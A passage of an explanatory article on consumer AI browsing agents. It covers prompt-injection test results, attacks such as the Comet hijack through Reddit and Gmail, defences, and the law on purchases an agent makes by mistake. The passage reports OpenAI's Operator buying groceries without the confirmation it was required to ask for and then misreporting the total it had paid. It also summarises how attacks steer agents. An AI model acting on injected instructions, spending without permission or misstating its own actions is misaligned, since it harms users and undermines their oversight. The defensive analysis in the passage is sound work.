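The tests differ too much to rank the two companies against each other. Operator's figures, for example, leave out the separate monitor that OpenAI relied on as its main defence, so the finished product should have done better. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, and they show progress. On the test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic reported that resistance to injection had improved more than anything else in its tests of agent safety. The table does not include the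 newer models that both companies released in November 2026, which are covered in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce that result. Attackers also deliberately look for whatever the test left out, as Zenity did.

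Critics of low rates have a further reply, which is that an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack on GPT-6 Sol has a 2.87% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts and about a 95% chance in 100. Planting a hundred posts or sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing.

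The formula somewhat overstates the effect of repeated attempts. Starting from Opus 4.6's 17.8%, it predicts 86% after only ten attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200. Attempts are evidently not independent, and in some situations the attack seems to fail however often the attacker tries. Still, a company that quoted only the single-attempt figure would badly understate the danger, since more than half of the attacks on Opus 4.6 eventually succeeded even with safeguards in place. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is more reassuring because it already allows for 15 attempts, though a patient attacker would make more.

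### What developers can do

Much of the recent progress comes from training models against automated attackers. OpenAI trained one, called GPT-Red, through self-play. Its direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time, far less often than its indirect ones. This is probably because a model can refuse a user who asks it to break a rule, but an agent has to use what it reads on a page to do its job. Anthropic tests its Chrome extension with an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, which is closer to what a determined criminal would do than a fixed list of attacks. It measures the model both alone and with added safeguards.

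Other defences work outside the model. Chaikin and Sahib want browsers to mark page content as untrusted and to check every action an agent proposes against the user's request. MultiOn's example of field 7 shows why checking against the request is better than checking the form of a command. If the user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, the check could stop the agent from opening Gmail. It would help less if the user had asked to buy a refrigerator, because typing in a card number is an expected part of that task.

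Li and colleagues recommend that agents visit only approved sites, and ask the user before going to a new one or downloading a file. This would have interrupted their own attack when the agent went from Reddit to the fake shop. It would have done less against the attack on Comet, in which the agent read the attacker's instructions on Reddit, found the login code in Gmail and posted it back to Reddit, because the user would probably have approved those sites. Asking the user before sensitive actions is another common safeguard, but Zenity's attack on Claude got past it.

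OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reported. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said more bluntly, "This is not a bug we can patch away". His colleague Stav Cohen advises people to assume that somebody will hijack their agent and to remove any access it doesn't need. Zenity gains from this view because it sells protection for AI agents, but the advice is good because it limits what an attacker can reach even if other defences fail. For an extension like MultiOn's, following it would have meant running the agent in a separate browser profile, logged in only to the sites the task required.

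## What protected users from unintended purchases, and who was liable?

An agent can waste its user's money without any attacker. It may misread a date, choose the wrong item or place an order when the user only wanted to know the price. MultiOn and the companies that followed it relied mainly on having the agent ask the user before paying. When that safeguard fails, the user usually bears the loss, and as of late 2026 the law does little to change that.

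### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. An agent that seems reliable on any one page can therefore be unreliable over a whole task.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 0.7% |
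| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 61% |

Garg told Cerebral Valley in early 2024 that MultiOn had just run for 500 steps "without any issues". An agent would need to get about 99.86% of its steps right to have even a 50% chance of doing that. But one good run doesn't show that MultiOn was that accurate. The steps may have been repetitive, and the calculation underestimates the chances of an agent that can notice a mistake and go back.

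Most failures only waste time, because the agent gets stuck and buys nothing. The expensive mistakes are those that don't stop the agent from completing the purchase. If an agent picks June 13 in an airline's calendar instead of June 12, the site will still accept the booking. The best time for a check is therefore just before payment, when the mistake is still visible on the page and no money has been spent.

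### MultiOn's safeguards

MultiOn's agent was designed to ask for confirmation before making a purchase. In Garg's example of a $1,000 flight from San Francisco to New York, the agent could put the flight in the cart and go to the checkout, but then it would describe what it had chosen and ask whether to buy it. He said the system would "usually" ask, so he did not guarantee it. For tasks running in the background, he planned to send the user a notification, possibly with a screenshot.

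The second safeguard was the experimental critic model, which compared the agent's actions with the original request. Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that wrong purchases were harder to detect than unfinished ones because the agent might count them as successes. If the user had specified a date, a critic could catch a flight booked for the wrong day. But Labenz pointed out that a booking can also be wrong in less obvious ways, such as a poor choice among the available flights or a missing frequent-flyer number. A critic can't check a preference the user never mentioned, and if it is built on a similar model, it may misread the page the same way the agent did.

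MultiOn's blacklist of banks and other risky sites was the firmest safeguard, because a listed site stayed blocked even if the agent became confused. However, it covered only the sites that someone at MultiOn had thought to list, and blocking a bank's website did not stop the agent from spending the money in the account at a shop with a saved debit card. MultiOn could not block shops without giving up much of what the product was for.

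### Were the mistakes reversible?

Garg defended releasing an imperfect agent by contrasting it with a self-driving car, which has to be extremely reliable because its mistakes can kill people. A consumer web agent might send the wrong message or make "a slightly wrong purchase", he said, but people can apologise for the message or return the order. He kept MultiOn away from business customers at first because he thought the risks were higher for them.

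He was right about an ordinary order from a large shop. If the agent buys a blue kettle instead of a red one, the user can return it, losing some time and perhaps the postage. Groceries are harder to return because few shops take back fresh food such as eggs.

How much a user loses on a mistaken non-refundable booking depends on how soon they notice it. The US Department of Transportation has long required airlines to give people who book at least a week ahead 24 hours either to cancel for a full refund or to hold the fare without paying. A user who notices the mistake within that time may lose nothing, but after that may lose the whole fare. An agent working in the background makes late discovery more likely.

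The argument is weakest for payments between individuals. In the same interview, Labenz said Venmo transfers were hard to undo, and he doubted that Venmo had a procedure for customers whose agent had sent money by mistake. Unlike a shop, a stranger who receives $500 has no returns policy or reputation to protect and may keep the money.

Garg also considered one mistake at a time in his argument. He hoped that people would eventually run 100 agents at once. If each had a 1% chance of buying the wrong thing, the user would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong purchase. He acknowledged a larger version of this problem, saying that a failure in such a general agent could set off a "very massive chain reaction" before the company could stop it.

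### The $31 eggs

OpenAI's Operator had a similar confirmation step. When it launched in January 2025, OpenAI's rule, as quoted by Futurism, was that it should ask for approval before "submitting an order or sending an email", but within weeks it bought something without asking.

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, described the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had told Operator only to look for the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged in to grocery services so that it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It moved to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he learned from his credit card app that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, or $31.43 with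 delivery, tip and other fees.

Operator then reported the total as $19.68, so a user who relied on its summary would not have known the real cost. In another of Fowler's tests, it missed a minus sign and presented a $13 saving on his internet bill as a plan costing $13 a month. Because the model that misreads a price also writes the confirmation message, a user may approve a price that differs from the one on the page.

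OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and it promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases. In Operator's system card, OpenAI had reported that the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases that called for it. If that rate held for real purchases, Operator would more likely than not skip confirmation at least once in ten purchases. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI had also found consequential mistakes in 13 of 100 sample tasks. One was a medication reminder set for the wrong date, an error that can cause harm a refund would not repair.

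The egg purchase shows a weakness in the design. The model itself judged when to ask for permission, so an agent that misunderstood the task could also misjudge whether it needed to ask. The mistake was cheap, and one reporter's experience is little evidence of how often such purchases happen. OpenAI kept the same basic approach in later versions. ChatGPT's agent mode asks before making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers, AARP reports.

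### Do people read what they approve?

A confirmation step also needs a user who pays attention. Suppose an agent has chosen the wrong item with probability e, asks for approval with probability a, and the user notices the mistake with probability r. If these are independent, the chance of a wrong purchase is

e · (1 − a · r)

With e at 10% and a at 92%, the risk is 0.8% if the user always notices and 5.4% if the user notices half the time. In the second case, making users more attentive would reduce the risk far more than making the agent ask every time.

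The best recent evidence on how carefully users review an agent's requests comes from programming. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. In a separate study, Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have supervised it more loosely instead of approving each step. That works for code because programmers can usually restore an earlier version, but it is riskier for payments. Shoppers may read a request to spend $1,000 more carefully than a programmer reads the twentieth request to edit a file, but these figures don't measure that.

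A spending limit enforced outside the model works even when no one is watching. If Fowler had given Instacart only a virtual card with a $20 limit, the egg purchase would have failed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, goes further by having the user digitally sign a record of what the agent may buy. The signed record can also serve as evidence in a dispute. Either safeguard could still miss a ticket bought at the right price for the wrong day, especially if the user's instructions were vague.

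### The agent buys the wrong ticket

Suppose Garg's example goes wrong. A user asks for a flight from San Francisco to New York on June 12, and the agent buys a non-refundable $1,000 ticket for June 13 without asking. The user notices two days later, and the airline refuses a refund.

A user probably cannot avoid liability for a purchase by arguing that no human agreed to it. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, automated systems can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The drafters' commentary anticipated software that would learn from experience and left courts free to treat it as an "electronic agent". It is therefore settled that software can make a binding contract, but less clear what happens when the software does something its user told it not to do.

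Section 10 of the same law lets a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system cancel its effect if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also notify the company promptly, return anything they received and not have benefited from it. The user in this case would have trouble relying on this rule because it covers errors "made by the individual", and the agent made this one. Even if a court treated the agent's error as the user's own, the airline probably showed a page with the date and price before taking payment. That page would have provided a chance to correct the date, even though the agent clicked through it.

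Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A court can release someone from a contract because of their own mistake, but usually only if the other side knew or should have known of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An airline has no reason to question an ordinary booking for June 13, though it might if someone ordered 40 seats on the same flight in one passenger's name.

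Some scholars would apply the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to such cases. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed treating software as a legal agent, so that its authority would help determine which contracts bind its user. US law does not generally recognise a computer program as an agent in that sense. Even if it did, the user might still lose the $1,000, because a human agent can bind an employer by appearing to have authority, and an airline that sees a logged-in customer with a valid card has little reason to doubt that the purchase is authorised.

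The user could instead ask the bank to treat the payment as unauthorised. In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, and limits a customer's losses when another person takes money without authority. But it does not protect a customer who gave that person the card or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this exception even when the person exceeds the customer's instructions. A customer who lends a relative a debit card for groceries is fully liable if the relative buys a television.

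An AI agent is not a person under the regulation, so the comparison with the relative is inexact. A bank could argue that the customer made the payment using a tool, which would leave the customer no better off. The customer would have a stronger case if an attacker caused the payment through hidden instructions. Different rules limit liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but they don't count a payment as unauthorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The right to dispute goods that never arrived doesn't help, because the airline delivered the ticket the agent ordered.

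### What the developer owes

The user may reasonably want the developer to pay, since it made the software that chose the wrong date. The first obstacle is the developer's terms of service. When Operator launched, OpenAI's consumer terms limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under those terms, a subscriber in the first month of a $200 plan could recover at most $200 of the $1,000, and only after establishing that OpenAI was liable. Some consumer laws override such limits.

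Product liability law is a poor fit for unintended purchases because, in the United States, it mainly covers injuries and property damage, and courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product. Users might have a better claim based on the developer's own promises. If a company advertised that its agent always asked before paying, and the agent didn't ask, the user could argue that the company had misled them. Hedged wording, such as Garg's "usually" and OpenAI's "should", would make that argument harder.

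*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, offers a limited analogy. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision supports holding a developer to what its agent tells its user, such as a wrong total. It gives no reason to make the airline in the ticket case pay, because that airline said nothing false and the faulty software was acting for the buyer.

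California has since written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or blame the plaintiff for part of it. The law does not create a new right to compensation, so the ticket buyer would still need a valid claim against the developer. A user whose agent harmed somebody else could not use the autonomy defense either.

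The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data, such as family photographs deleted by an agent. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so users could not rely on it to recover the price of a ticket that an agent bought by mistake.

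In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that people and companies should owe others at least as much care when they use an AI agent as when they use a human one. This is a sensible principle for protecting third parties, but the ticket buyer's dispute is with the developer whose service they chose, and the terms of service matter more in that dispute.

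### Can a shop keep the agent out?

Shops may not want agents to buy from them. In October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity demanding that it stop presenting its Comet browser as Google Chrome, identify its AI agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco issued a temporary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found that using an agent to enter customers' accounts against the site owner's wishes might break the law even with the customers' permission.

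The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction on August 4. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how Comet worked. The browser ran on the user's computer and sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions. Only the browser communicated with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool. They were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law so broadly that ordinary users could be liable.

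MultiOn's extension also worked through the user's own browser, so it would probably have benefited from this reasoning. The Rabbit r1 and Operator are harder cases because their browsers ran on company servers, which contacted the websites directly. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid such direct connections. This gives developers a legal reason to choose the design that can expose every account open in a user's everyday browser.

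Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store. Both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Muse's users saw a message saying the agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

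A user's permission is therefore enough, for now, to keep an agent like Comet from breaking the federal hacking law in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. It does not require a shop to allow the agent, and it does not free the user from the shop's terms. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left other claims open. ZwillGen quotes them as saying there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for agents. But if another court applied the same reasoning to the $1,000 ticket, it would probably find that the user had bought it, using the agent as a tool.
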